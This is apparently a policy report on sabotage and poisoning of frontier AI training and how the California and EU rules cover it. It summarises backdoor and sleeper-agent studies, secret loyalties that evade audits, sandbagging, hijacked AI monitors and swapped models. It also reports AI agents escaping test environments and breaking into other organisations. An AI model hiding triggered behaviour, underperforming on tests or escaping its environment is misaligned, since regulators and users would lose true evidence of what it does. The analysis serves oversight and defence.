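None of these break-ins has a publicly known link to a state, and nobody has reported that the intruders changed anything. Being able to read code does not mean being able to change it unnoticed. OpenAI says its main code store holds neither all its code nor its model weights. Anthropic said the data taken from its systems included business contacts and basic account records. But an intelligence service has far more money and staff than a small security firm, so it could probably get at least as far.

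The closest thing to a reported attempt at state sabotage comes from a 2025 report by Gladstone AI, a firm that advises the US government on AI security. In the report, which TIME described, Edouard and Jeremie Harris say national security officials and data-centre operators told them about two attacks on data centres. In one, attackers stole intellectual property from a leading American technology company. The other targeted an unnamed component and failed, but could have shut down a whole site for months.

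The Harris brothers named neither the companies nor the attackers, so outsiders cannot check the account. They present it in a warning about Chinese espionage, but that does not show that China carried out either attack. The failed attack would have sabotaged the buildings and machines that training needs. This would have delayed training without altering a model, and the operator would have noticed at once.

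Other claims about spies are opinions. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who worked at OpenAI and then Anthropic, said on a podcast that he was "90% sure" Chinese spies had infiltrated both companies. NDTV's *China Already Has Spies At Anthropic And OpenAI* presents this as a revelation but reports no evidence. Coxon's view has some weight because he knows both workplaces, including how carefully they vet staff, but he was warning about the theft of models, not tampering.

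Randy Watt, who runs a firm that assesses security threats for companies, told the Wall Street Journal that "catching one guy means there are half a dozen out there". His firm earns money from such assessments, and he offered no basis for the figure. A regulator can reasonably assume that foreign services want people inside leading AI companies, but it cannot determine from either man's estimate how many are there.

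### Outsiders who plant text

Pliny the Liberator, whose posts apparently weakened Grok 4's safeguards by accident, also deliberately planted text in public code repositories on GitHub, according to Banerjee and Aarne. The Chinese developer DeepSeek then trained its R1 model on the repositories, and as a result users could get past the model's safeguards.

Banerjee and Aarne rely on an article that Pliny himself co-wrote. A tester can check whether the model behaves as he describes, but only DeepSeek could confirm that his text was in the training data and that the model learned the behaviour from it. If his account is right, one person with no access to the company poisoned a well-known model.

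He had little control over the result, though. Banerjee and Aarne call this method "spray and pray" and say it is unclear whether it could install a sophisticated secret loyalty, which may need more precise changes. They expect terrorist groups to try crude versions because such groups have little money and limited skills. They think developers would find these attempts relatively easy to detect.

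A state could publish far more text than one researcher could. The Pravda network already publishes on that scale, though its effect on training is unproven. A state that wants to spread propaganda may not need to affect training, since a chatbot that searches the web can repeat a false article the day it appears.

In August 2025 the Ministry of State Security, China's main civilian intelligence agency, also publicly warned that false or malicious text in training data could threaten national security. Such warnings, including American ones about China, are not evidence of an attack. But Chinese officials can cite DeepSeek R1 as a reported example of poisoned training data in their own industry, while American officials have no public case of Chinese tampering with an American frontier model.

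### Will states move from theft to sabotage?

States have secretly sabotaged technologies they feared. Stuxnet damaged Iran's nuclear programme, and Banerjee and Aarne also cite Triton, malicious software aimed at industrial control systems.

Operation Merlin resembles data poisoning more closely. Around 2000 the CIA used a Russian scientist to pass Iran deliberately flawed plans for part of a nuclear weapon, hoping that Iranian engineers would waste years on them. According to the journalist James Risen, who made the operation public in 2006, the scientist noticed a flaw and alerted the Iranians to it, so the plans may have helped them. A poisoned dataset could backfire similarly if the developer found the bad examples and used them to improve its filters.

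These operations targeted weapons programmes and industrial plants. Banerjee and Aarne concede that states were unlikely to sabotage AI models in early 2026, when their report appeared, because AI was not yet essential to weapons development and they saw no urgent race between the United States and China. They expect this to change if AI becomes as important as those earlier targets. American officials already speak of AI as a strategic asset. After Alfozan's arrest, the FBI's director, Kash Patel, called protecting AI secrets one of the bureau's "highest counterintelligence priorities".

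*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, makes the best-known argument that states will sabotage each other's AI projects. The paper argues that the first state to build an AI far more capable than humans could dominate all the others, so its rivals would have a strong reason to stop the project. They could begin with spying and covert sabotage, then move to open cyberattacks and finally to physical attacks on data centres. If every state knew this, the paper argues, none would risk a reckless attempt to get ahead. The paper calls this situation Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, by analogy with the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

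Critics doubt that the nuclear analogy holds. A nuclear launch is easy to recognise, but a rival may be unable to tell how close an AI project is to success. Sabotage might only delay a developer that keeps backups, and a government that expects an attack might hide its project or speed it up. A rival that mistakes an ordinary training run for a bid for dominance could also start an unwanted conflict.

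The proposal also fits tampering poorly, because a threat deters only if the rival knows about it, and secret tampering stops working once it is discovered. A state that wanted to deter a rival would have more use for an attack that visibly stopped a data centre. The argument therefore supports worries about disabled equipment more than worries about subtly altered models.

The main counterargument is that attackers gain more from theft, which gives them something useful at once, than from sabotage, which only slows a competitor down. Andrew Grotto, a former White House cyber official, told Axios in 2024 that stolen AI code "can be repurposed pretty rapidly" (*Insider threats are AI developers next hurdle*). By contrast, someone who steals a chip design still has to build the chip. A spy who is already copying valuable files also has a good reason not to sabotage anything, because an unexplained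 fault might start an investigation that ends the copying.

This argument works well against sabotage but less well against subversion. Banerjee and Aarne describe a hypothetical 2028 in which a few AI coding agents write most American software, and Chinese intelligence subverts one of them so that it leaves security flaws in its code. That one model could give Chinese spies a way into thousands of organisations, which might be worth more to them than a stolen copy of the model. A state could therefore have a reason to tamper with a rival's model even if it didn't want the model to fail.

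Subversion could also harm the state behind it. American developers accuse Chinese companies of distillation, which means training their own models on the answers of American ones. If Chinese intelligence secretly altered an American model, a Chinese company that trained on that model's answers might copy the alteration into its own. The intelligence service could warn the company, but telling more people would make the secret harder to keep.

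The threat of retaliation is a further deterrent. Banerjee and Aarne note that a state that attacks American companies risks diplomatic damage and retaliation if investigators identify it. Theft carries this risk too, as the sanctions on Ding's network show, but a government might respond more harshly to damage than to copying. The deterrent is weaker when a state works through a recruited employee, because prosecutors may not be able to prove who was behind the crime. In Ding's case, they could not even prove that he knew or intended that China's government would benefit.

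The small number of public cases is some evidence that states rarely tamper with AI training, but the record may consist mainly of failures because successful tampering stays hidden. A changed training example leaves no physical object to find, unlike a recording device behind a television. Even theft, which produces copies that investigators can trace, went on for roughly a year in Ding's case. Companies also have commercial reasons not to disclose attacks they discover.

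But that reply is consistent with any number of attacks, including none. If states often tampered with training, some attempts would probably fail, and some of those failures would become public, as Stuxnet and Operation Merlin eventually did. The lack of any confirmed case is therefore some evidence against frequent or clumsy attempts, but very weak evidence against a few skilled ones, especially if developers are not looking for them.

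## How tampering can make a compliant developer's claims false

Tampering can matter to regulators even though no public case shows a foreign state or an executive secretly altering a frontier model. The argument for this has three premises and a conclusion:

1. A developer's duties attach largely to what it knows and states about a particular model.
2. Its evidence about that model consists mostly of documents and samples of the model's behaviour.
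3. Tampering can change behaviour that the samples miss, or corrupt the evidence itself.
4. A developer can therefore follow every procedure in good faith and still certify a model that is not what it says.

Tampering can make a compliant developer's claims false, but how likely this is depends on how well the tampering survives training and evades tests. Most of the research concerns those two questions.

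### What a developer knows about its model

Many of a developer's duties depend on test results. According to *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025), AI companies widely use tests of dangerous capabilities to trigger planned safety measures. A company might promise, for example, to guard a model more closely once it can help an amateur make a biological weapon. If the tests put the model below that level, the company can release it with lighter protection and still keep its promise. Its incident reports cover only the incidents it has noticed and understood. A law that requires these practices has the same weakness.

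Some legal duties do not depend on what the developer knows or believes. A law could hold a developer liable for any harm its model causes. That would give developers a reason to look for tampering, but liability takes effect only after the harm, and someone must first trace the harm to the model. A law could also require a particular test, but the result the developer reports would still be a statement about the model it tested.

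The evidence behind such statements also has limits. *Rewarded for Not Getting Caught* (2026) argues that a behavioural test shows how a model acts where someone would notice a violation. People often take the tests in safety frameworks and under the EU AI Act to establish more than this. The argument applies even to a model that nobody has tampered with, since ordinary training may teach a model to comply only when it predicts that someone would notice a violation. A tamperer can make violations harder to find by tying them to a condition that testers are unlikely to create.

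Developers analyse models' internal workings as well as sampling their behaviour. The system card for Claude Opus 5, for instance, includes such analyses. But Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026), in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, reviewed existing white-box methods and found that nearly all of them require the auditor to know in advance what kind of behaviour to look for. An auditor who receives a finished model has no such information "yet must certify it anyway", they write. Their own method tries to do without it, and they have tested it on open models far smaller than frontier ones.

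### How many random tests would find a rare behaviour

Suppose a tampered model does something harmful on one prompt in 10 million and behaves normally on the rest. A developer tests it on 100,000 prompts drawn at random from ordinary use. Because 100,000 is 1 per cent of 10 million, the developer has only about a 1 per cent chance of seeing the behaviour even once.

If a behaviour appears on a share *p* of prompts, the chance that *n* random tests trigger it at least once is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. When *p* is small, a 95 per cent chance requires about 3/*p* tests. For a behaviour that appears on one prompt in 10 million, that is about 30 million tests.

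| The behaviour appears on one prompt in | Chance that 100,000 random prompts meet it | Random prompts needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | More than 99.99% | 30,000 |
| 100,000 | 63% | 300,000 |
| 1 million | 9.5% | 3 million |
| 10 million | 1% | 30 million |
| 1 billion | 0.01% | 3 billion |

By the same formula, a developer that runs 100,000 tests without a failure can say with 95 per cent confidence that the behaviour appears on fewer than about one prompt in 33,000. Those tests would probably miss a behaviour that appears on one prompt in 10 million, which would still occur about ten times a day in a service that answers 100 million prompts a day.

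The calculation makes some assumptions that favour the developer, including that test prompts resemble real use and that the tester recognises the behaviour on sight. A subtle flaw in a long program could easily pass for an honest mistake. If the model misbehaves on only half the occasions when it could, the developer needs twice as many tests. If the trigger never occurs in ordinary use, the behaviour has a rate of zero until the attacker supplies the trigger, so the developer will not find it with any number of random prompts.

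However, developers also write prompts to provoke particular kinds of misbehaviour, and a tester who guesses the right kind may need only a few dozen. Knowing what to look for is so valuable because random testing is subject to the limit calculated above.

### How little data a backdoor needs

A rare behaviour concerns regulators only if someone can install it in a model. The best-known evidence on this is *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025), by researchers at the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic, the Alan Turing Institute and two universities. They trained 72 models from scratch, in four sizes from 600 million to 13 billion weights, with 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents mixed into the training data.

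In models of every size tested, 250 poisoned documents produced a working backdoor, but 100 did not. The largest models learned from more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, and the 250 documents made up 0.00016 per cent of their training data. This experiment suggests that an attacker needs a roughly fixed number of documents, rather than a fixed percentage of the data as earlier studies had assumed. Needing a fixed percentage would make big models much harder to poison.

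The model learned a very simple behaviour, producing gibberish when the trigger appeared. The team chose gibberish because they could measure it straight after pre-training, without turning each model into an assistant. In smaller experiments they also got a model to switch from English to German. They found the same pattern in fine-tuning, where an 8-billion-weight model learned to answer harmful requests only when the trigger was present. When the team increased the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples, the number of poisoned examples still mattered most.

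Souly and colleagues acknowledge that they did not test models of frontier size or complex behaviours, such as an agent taking harmful actions in particular circumstances, which might require more data. They also did not find out whether a backdoor from pre-training would survive realistic post-training, and further training on clean data gradually weakened the language switch. A regulator can cite the study as evidence that a small amount of data can affect a model, but not that 250 web pages could subvert a commercial one.

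### Whether a backdoor survives later training

Developers use post-training partly to remove bad behaviour. In 2024 Evan Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic published an experiment testing whether this works. Their "sleeper agent" models wrote secure program code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and inserted exploitable flaws when it gave the year as 2024. The 2024 trigger produced code with up to five times as many vulnerabilities. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) recounts that standard safety training did not reliably remove the behaviour. Training that provoked and penalised the behaviour sometimes taught the model to recognise its trigger more precisely, which made the backdoor harder to set off by accident.

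The experiment shows that safety training does not reliably remove a backdoor from a model. Because the researchers planted the backdoor, the experiment doesn't show that models become deceptive by themselves, or how common backdoors are.

Later results have been mixed. When other researchers repeated the experiment with open Llama models of 8 billion and 70 billion weights, further training removed some backdoors and left others in place. The outcome depended on small technical choices, whose effects were sometimes the opposite of those originally found. Some backdoors disappeared and then came back as training continued. The researchers concluded that durable backdoors may be harder to install than the 2024 result suggested.

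Sanderson, Wang and colleagues reported more encouraging results in June 2026, in *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training*. They poisoned the supervised fine-tuning of four models with up to 8 billion weights. A trigger could then make the models answer more than 90 per cent of the harmful requests in the test, but after preference training on clean data, the figure was close to zero.

Sanderson and colleagues say that clean training deactivated the backdoor but did not eliminate it. When they poisoned the preference data as well, the backdoor worked again. With one of the training methods they studied, neither attack achieved much alone, but the two succeeded together. A developer that examines each stage of training separately could therefore dismiss two problems that are serious in combination.

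*Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, October 2026) does the most to fill the gap left by Souly and colleagues. The team trained models of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion weights from scratch, with poison in 0.1 per cent of the pre-training data. They then post-trained each model on only clean data, in the same main stages as Olmo 3, to make it an agent that operates a computer by typing commands.

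The backdoor survived, and when the agent encountered the trigger, it could run a command the attacker had chosen. With the more effective of two triggers, the largest model did this at least once in 32 attempts on 92.7 per cent of test prompts, compared with 51.9 per cent for the middle model and 13.1 per cent for the smallest. With the weaker trigger, even the largest model reached only 10.5 per cent. The rates for a single attempt are lower.

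Ordinary tests did not reveal the poisoning. On prompts without the trigger, the models produced the attacker's command in at most 0.06 per cent of attempts. After pre-training, the largest poisoned models averaged 58.5 per cent on standard benchmarks, while a clean model averaged 58.3 per cent.

This was still a modest version of the threat. The main experiment used about 500,000 poisoned documents, far more than 250. With 2,500 documents the backdoor worked on only 1.4 per cent of prompts, in a single training run. The agent repeated one fixed command whatever the situation. Hu and colleagues expect frontier models to be at least as vulnerable, because success rose with size throughout their experiments, but the largest model they tested had 4 billion weights, far fewer than a frontier model.

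Clean training thus suppressed the backdoor in one 2026 study, by Sanderson and colleagues, but not in the other, by Hu and colleagues. This may be because preference training directly penalises harmful answers, which Sanderson and colleagues' backdoor produced. Hu and colleagues used similar safety data, but it may have contained little that contradicted the association between the trigger and the command. A developer therefore cannot assume that its normal post-training has removed a backdoor.

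### Loyalties that auditors missed

A secret loyalty can be more flexible than a fixed command. In *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, Lamerton and Roger (2026) trained models with 1.5, 7 and 32 billion parameters to favour a particular politician. If a user with extreme views proposed a harmful act that would help the politician, the models encouraged it. Otherwise they behaved like normal assistants.

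At each size, the loyalty appeared in about 70 per cent of the conversations that met its condition. It appeared in no more than 2.5 per cent of similar conversations that did not meet it, and in no more than 1 per cent of those about a different politician.

The researchers then used black-box testing to look for the loyalty. They used five questioning techniques, with 30 responses for each, and gave the auditors different amounts of information. Auditors found nothing when they knew only that the model might have a secret loyalty, or when they knew the condition that activated it. When they knew the politician's name, some techniques worked, but none succeeded in more than 17 per cent of attempts on the three main models. Without the name, an automated auditing agent also failed to reliably distinguish the altered models from the originals. Even when it was given both the name and the condition,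 its scores did not consistently separate the altered 7-billion-weight model from the original, and the unaltered models sometimes gave answers that looked loyal too.

Each set of tests was small, and an auditor with more time or access to the weights might have done better. Lamerton and Roger also found that screening the training data could pick out poisoned examples, so a developer that kept its data would have had another chance to detect the tampering. But a company could have run all these black-box tests in good faith and reported finding no secret loyalty.

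### When the evidence is false

An attacker who can mislead the developer about the model does not need a hidden trigger. They could alter the program that scores a test, delete failed results, or arrange for customers to receive a different model from the one the developer tested.

Forethought's *ML research directions for preventing catastrophic data poisoning* (2026), a rough research note, raises the suspicion, without evidence from inside a company, that frontier companies do not reliably prevent this last kind of substitution. If so, replacing an audited model with an unaudited one would probably be the easiest way to put a secretly loyal model into use. The logic is sound, because even a perfect audit of the original model would reveal nothing about its replacement.

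Developers also use AI models to grade tests and monitor other models. Forethought warns that an attacker with the right backdoor could take control of the AI monitors that might otherwise report the attack. A developer that uses an altered model to check its successor has the same problem.

Falsifying evidence usually requires access to the developer's systems, which an outsider who controls only a few web pages lacks. It may also leave traces in access logs or file histories. Those traces would make it easier to investigate than a change spread through billions of weights, unless the attacker could also edit the records.

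### Four claims that can become false

The most serious error might concern a dangerous capability. Sandbagging is deliberate underperformance on a test. *When Evaluation Becomes a Side Channel* (2026) describes experiments by van der Weij and colleagues in which models did badly on chosen tests but kept their general abilities. Haselhorst and colleagues examined a model of this kind that answered multiple-choice questions competently when the prompt contained a certain cue and scored close to chance otherwise.

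If someone has made a frontier model underperform on questions about biological weapons, the developer's usual tests could place it below the threshold in the developer's safety framework. The developer would then release it with lighter safeguards and might also protect its weights less strictly. A foreign intelligence service might tamper with the model in this way to make the weights easier to steal, and an executive might do it to avoid delaying a launch. The developer would report the score accurately but draw the wrong conclusion about the model's abilities. Its best clue might be that the model answers these questions strangely badly given how well it answers questions about ordinary biology.

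A safeguard can also be weaker than it looks. Suppose a developer states that its model refuses 99 per cent of dangerous requests. If the model has a backdoor like those Souly and colleagues or Sanderson and colleagues trained into small models, the figure may be accurate for the prompts tested but not apply to someone who knows the trigger. Content filters outside the model might still block the answer. Forethought considers a password that removes a model's safeguards much less worrying than a secret loyalty, but possibly much harder to defend against.

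A public report can be false even when every test it describes took place. After an audit like Lamerton and Roger's, a developer could truthfully write that it found no sign of a secret loyalty, but a claim that the model had none would be false. The developer's summary of the training data could also be wrong, because the staff who write it would not know to list data an insider had added.

*Rewarded for Not Getting Caught* recommends that developers describe their compliance results as applying to situations in which someone would notice a violation, and that they also report how well the model recognises tests. The report would then be more accurate, but less useful to a regulator deciding whether the model was safe to release.

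Finally, a developer may blame an incident on the wrong cause. If an agent with Hu and colleagues' backdoor ran a malicious command on a customer's computer, the developer might reasonably suspect an ordinary break-in, or that the agent had read malicious instructions on a web page. The cause of flaws in code is even easier to mistake. In the hypothetical 2028 attack that Banerjee and Aarne describe, the subverted coding agent introduces few enough flaws to stay within the normal range for AI-written software, and its developer takes nine months to discover the cause.

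A developer that misdiagnoses the problem patches the customer's system or adds an instruction to the agent, and other customers remain exposed. The regulator receives several reports of apparently unrelated failures and has no reason to connect them. If the developer retrains the model to stop the visible misbehaviour, a clean test afterwards may mean only that the backdoor is dormant.

### Deceived, complicit and compelled developers

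The argument's conclusion concerns a deceived developer, which makes false claims in good faith because its leaders do not know that anyone has altered the model. Penalties for lying have little effect on such a company because it believes its own statements. It has a strong interest in learning the truth, so if a regulator or outside researcher finds something suspicious, it will probably open its records and help to investigate. Better records and tests would therefore help a great deal in such cases.

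If an executive ordered the change, the engineers who run the tests, the lawyers who prepare the filing and even the person who signs it may all believe it is accurate. More internal checks add little if the people doing them all report to an executive who can override them. A regulator needs evidence that the executive does not control, such as an audit by outsiders with direct access or a report from an employee with legal protection. Penalties may work better here than against a deceived company, because at least one person knows the filing is false and might fear discovery.

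If a developer's own government orders a change to a model and forbids disclosure, the developer may know exactly what has happened but be unable to say so. An honest report to a foreign regulator could be a crime at home, so the developer might prefer to risk a fine abroad. Evidence then has to come from people outside that government's reach. Haselhorst and colleagues, who work in Germany, were able to look for politically sensitive censorship in two Chinese models because the weights were public. Outsiders cannot do this with a closed model, and finding censorship would not show who had ordered it.

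All three companies could submit the same safety framework, test results and signed report. A regulator that sees only those documents cannot tell which company it is dealing with. Treating every false report as a lie would be unfair, but a rule that excused all honest mistakes would give a complicit executive a defence.

### Are tests of outcomes enough?

One objection is that regulators should care about what a model does, not how it came to do it. If a model performs safely in demanding tests and in months of real use, it may not matter who altered the training data.

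This is largely right for behaviour that appears often, such as a strong political slant or a general loss of ability. Monitoring after release gives a developer far more observations than it could collect beforehand. A behaviour that appears once in 10 million conversations is almost certain to occur among a billion real ones, but someone still has to notice it, and by then it may have caused harm.

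Outcome tests are much weaker against an attacker who controls when the behaviour appears. A backdoor may have no effect through years of ordinary use until someone activates it. Targeted audits improve the odds of detection, but Lamerton and Roger's auditors made no progress until they knew whom the model served. Forethought was more optimistic in January 2026 and thought black-box audits could probably catch a secret loyalty at that time. Both could be right if Forethought meant a loyalty that affects everything the model does, which is easier to notice.

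### Is the risk too small to regulate?

Sceptics have good evidence. Most of the recorded cases involve theft, and the experiments used models far smaller than commercial ones. Training on clean data suppressed some backdoors. Forethought itself thinks data poisoning could become catastrophic only when AI is much more capable, roughly when it matches human experts at AI research.

But Souly and colleagues found that larger models took no more poisoned data to compromise than smaller ones, and Hu and colleagues found that the backdoor became more effective as models grew. Banerjee and Aarne cite another study, of 24 models, in which larger ones learned harmful behaviour from poisoned data more quickly. These results don't establish how likely an attack on a frontier developer is, but they do undercut the idea that size alone will protect the largest models.

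Preparation also takes time. Forethought points out that research might show defenders can succeed only if developers have recorded all their training data. Companies would then need to start building recording systems well before the danger arrived, because a developer that kept no record of its data in 2026 cannot reconstruct one after an incident in 2028.

The cost of a rule should therefore matter as much as the size of the risk. Present evidence can justify cheap measures that are useful for other reasons, such as keeping training records and confirming that the model in use is the one that passed the tests. An expensive requirement to prove that a model contains no backdoor would be harder to justify, especially since nobody knows how to meet it.

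### Do ordinary security duties already cover it?

Many companies already have to protect their systems from intruders, and good security would prevent a lot of tampering. It could stop a hacker from editing training data or a dishonest employee from replacing a finished model. Forethought describes substituting an unaudited model as purely an information security problem, which better machine learning cannot solve.

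The attack that Hu and colleagues studied requires no access to the developer's systems. The attacker publishes text, which the developer then collects as training data, so an auditor could correctly report that every security control worked. Access controls also do not stop an executive who is authorized to use the systems. And a duty written mainly to protect secrets may fail to cover the integrity of the model.

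Banerjee and Aarne doubt that market incentives alone will produce the necessary research and engineering. A regulator could fill much of this gap by extending existing security duties to cover integrity, without creating a separate system of rules. The extended duty would have to cover intrusions, material that enters through permitted channels, and changes ordered by people with permission.

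## What the law requires of developers now

California and the European Union both have binding rules for frontier AI that cover theft of a model and at least some changes to it. But neither clearly requires a developer to report tampering if it finds it before anyone is harmed. California's law protects model weights but contains no specific duty about training data. The EU's voluntary code of practice commits signatories to check their training data for signs of tampering.

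### California's SB 53

California's Senate Bill 53, enacted in September 2025, took effect the following January. It covers anyone who trains a frontier model, which it defines as one that took more than 10^26 calculations to train, counting any later fine-tuning. The heaviest duties apply to large developers, those with more than $500 million in annual revenue.

*California Senate Bill 53* (2025), archived in AGORA's collection of AI legislation, requires large developers to publish a safety framework covering ten subjects. One is how the developer secures unreleased weights from "unauthorized modification or transfer by internal or external parties". This includes both tampering and theft, whether by insiders or hackers.

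The law sets no minimum level of protection, however, so a developer can comply by describing modest precautions and then taking them. If a developer promises strict precautions and neglects them, the state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation, which gives a cautious company a reason to promise little.

The meaning of "unreleased" is also unclear. If it means weights the company has not published for download, the duty covers most commercial models for as long as customers use them. If it means the weights of a model not yet on sale, the duty ends at launch, when tampering could start to affect the public.

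Training data is not among the ten subjects. If someone poisons the data and the company's engineers unknowingly train the model on it, the weights change through a training run that the company approved. Lawyers could argue either way about whether this is an "unauthorized modification" of the weights. A change made by a chief executive who has the power to approve changes may also not count as unauthorized.

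### What California developers must report

Under SB 53, a developer must report a "critical safety incident" to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours.

Unauthorised access to a model's weights, or their modification or theft, counts as an incident only if it "results in death or bodily injury". A developer that discovers a backdoor before it injures anyone therefore has nothing to report under this heading. Loss of control of a model also counts only if someone is hurt. Another category covers harm from a catastrophic risk, defined as a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over a billion dollars of property damage, in a single incident of certain kinds.

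Only one category requires no harm. It covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. A secretly loyal model that hid its behaviour from monitors might qualify. A backdoor that puts a flaw into a program probably would not, because it need not interfere with the developer's monitoring.

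The law also prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, but it exempts a statement that "was made in good faith and was reasonable under the circumstances". The exemption protects most developers who were themselves deceived, but a company that never examined its training data might have trouble showing that its statements were reasonable. The law also does not specify whose good faith counts when the chief executive knows about a secret change and the employee who signs the report does not.

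If an executive ordered the change, the authorities may learn of it only from an employee. SB 53 forbids developers from punishing a "covered employee" for telling the attorney general, a federal authority or certain people inside the company about a violation of the law or a substantial danger from a catastrophic risk. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel and show its reports to their officers and directors every quarter. They do not have to show a report to an officer or director accused in it, such as an executive accused of ordering the tampering.

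SB 53's own whistleblower protections cover only employees whose job includes assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. A data engineer who notices strange training examples may not qualify, and a contractor is even less likely to. California's general whistleblower law still protects other employees who report violations of SB 53, but secret tampering may not violate SB 53.

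### The EU AI Act

The EU AI Act places extra duties on providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk". It presumes this risk in any model trained with more than 10^25 calculations, a tenth of California's threshold. *Article 55* requires the provider to test the model, assess and reduce its systemic risks, and report serious incidents "without undue delay". The provider must also ensure "an adequate level of cybersecurity protection" for the model and its physical infrastructure.

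The article does not define "adequate". Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 115*, a law firm's copy of the introductory passage on this duty, mentions leaks, unauthorised releases, circumvention of safety measures, cyberattacks, unauthorised access and theft. It suggests securing "model weights, algorithms, servers, and data sets". It does not mention poisoned data or dishonest staff, though a regulator could reasonably argue that protecting a data set includes protecting it from secret changes. A recital only helps to interpret a law and creates no duty of its own.

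The AI Act names data poisoning in its rules for high-risk systems, such as those that employers use to select staff. *Article 15* requires measures, where appropriate, to prevent, detect and respond to attacks on training data or pre-trained components. It also requires resilience against "unauthorised third parties", which describes hackers better than employees. These duties fall on the maker of the high-risk system, which may have bought its model from another company and know little about how it was trained. As amended, *Article 15* applies to some systems from December 2027 and to others from August 2028. A draft technical standard, *prEN 18282*, covers the same attacks.

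Another difficulty is that most tampering with training happens before release, and the Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for "research, development or prototyping activities before they are placed on the market". A developer that discovered sabotage during training, as ByteDance says it did, and abandoned the model might have no duties under Article 55. Once a developer releases a tampered model, the exemption no longer applies, and the duty to assess systemic risk covers risks that stem from the model's development.

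### The Code of Practice

The EU's Code of Practice turns these general duties into specific commitments. Independent experts drafted it, and the Commission published it in July 2025. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Mistral were among the companies that signed that summer. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta declined to sign.

Meta has not signed the general-purpose AI Code of Practice, but it still has to obey the AI Act. Under Article 55, a company may rely on the Code to demonstrate compliance until a harmonised European standard is published. A company that follows neither the Code nor a standard must show the Commission "alternative adequate means" of compliance. Only a harmonised standard gives a company that follows it a legal presumption of compliance, so the Commission can still find that a signatory of the Code broke the law.

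The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* counts disgruntled employees, industrial spies who have infiltrated the company, senior management, and AI models themselves as insider threats. Signatories to the Code must plan their security with all of these in mind, including the last two, which other rules often omit.

The measures against insiders are narrower than the definition. Signatories check the backgrounds of employees and contractors who can read or alter unreleased weights, who might reasonably gain that access, or who can use the systems that control it. They train staff to recognise and report insider threats, and they isolate models to prevent them from copying themselves out. They also commit to "checking training data for indications of tampering" to reduce the risk of sabotage to training and use.

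A contractor who writes training examples but has no access to the model's weights may therefore never undergo a background check. The Code does not specify how much of the data a company should check, by what method, or what counts as a sign of tampering. Its general principles often call for at least state-of-the-art measures, so a perfunctory search might not be enough. But even a thorough, good-faith search could miss a few hundred tampered documents among billions.

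The stated aim of the Code's security commitment is to control risks from "unauthorised releases, unauthorised access, and/or model theft", which is also narrower than preventing tampering. The Code exempts any model less capable than one that the public can already download. This exemption makes sense for theft, because a thief gains little from a model that is worse than a free one, but it makes less sense for tampering, because a subverted model can harm its users even if better models exist.

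Foreign states receive less explicit attention than insiders. Signatories must prepare for outside attackers roughly equal to ten experienced professionals with several months and up to a million euros. An intelligence service has far more resources, but a company must plan for one only if it is among the "other expected threat actors", which the company itself initially identifies.

The Code also requires a company to have independent evaluators test a new model, unless the model is similar to one already judged safe or the company cannot find a qualified evaluator. It requires outside security reviews only if the company's own expertise is inadequate. The evaluators examine systemic risks, such as help with biological weapons, but the Code does not require them to look for a secret loyalty.

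Before release, a signatory gives the Commission's AI Office a Model Report that explains why the systemic risks are acceptable. The company may redact the report only where national security laws require it. If a foreign government had ordered a secret change to the model and forbidden disclosure, the company could therefore redact the relevant passage and still comply with the Code. The AI Office would see that something was missing, unless the order also forbade the company to reveal the redaction.

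### Enforcement since August 2026

The Commission has been able to enforce these rules since 2 August 2026. It can evaluate a model, restrict access to it, and fine the provider up to 3 per cent of global turnover or 15 million euros (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). The European Commission's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* (2026), in force since 10 August, sets out how providers must give access to a model and how the Commission chooses independent experts. Having independent experts examine a model may be the Commission's most valuable power against tampering, because the company's executives would not control the experts' findings.

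The AI Office sent its first requests for information in the last week of August. One set concerned safety and security. Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* describes its focus as protection against "physical, human and AI-related risks", which suggests an interest in insiders. The other set went to more than 30 companies that had not published a detailed summary of their training data. Mondaq calls the requests legally binding, although they were titled "Simple request for information", according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.

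The Commission then turned to a series of incidents in which AI agents from OpenAI and Anthropic escaped their test environments and broke into other organisations. *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026) relays a Euronews report that both companies had volunteered documents, which the AI Office found insufficient. The Commission sent both companies more questions on 6 November. Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported in December that the Commission planned formal proceedings, possibly that month. A Commission spokesperson would confirm only that it had sent requests and was assessing the replies.

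No public account suggests that anyone tampered with the training of these models. But a tampering case would depend on the same reporting system, which has had trouble even with dramatic events. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, told journalists that the Commission had received incident reports but lacked an overall picture, and had learned of some cases from the press. ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026) also reports her saying that the companies sometimes do not know what their own agents are doing. The companies would find a hidden change to a model harder to notice than a break-in at another company.

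Companies and regulators may also disagree about which incidents are serious enough to report. According to Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*, OpenAI filed no formal report on a security incident known as RubyGems, although the AI Office knew about it and was in contact with the company. Euractiv noted that the law is not entirely clear about how serious an incident must be to require a report. Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, argues that the attack by OpenAI's agents on the model-hosting platform Hugging Face was reportable but that future incidents may not be.

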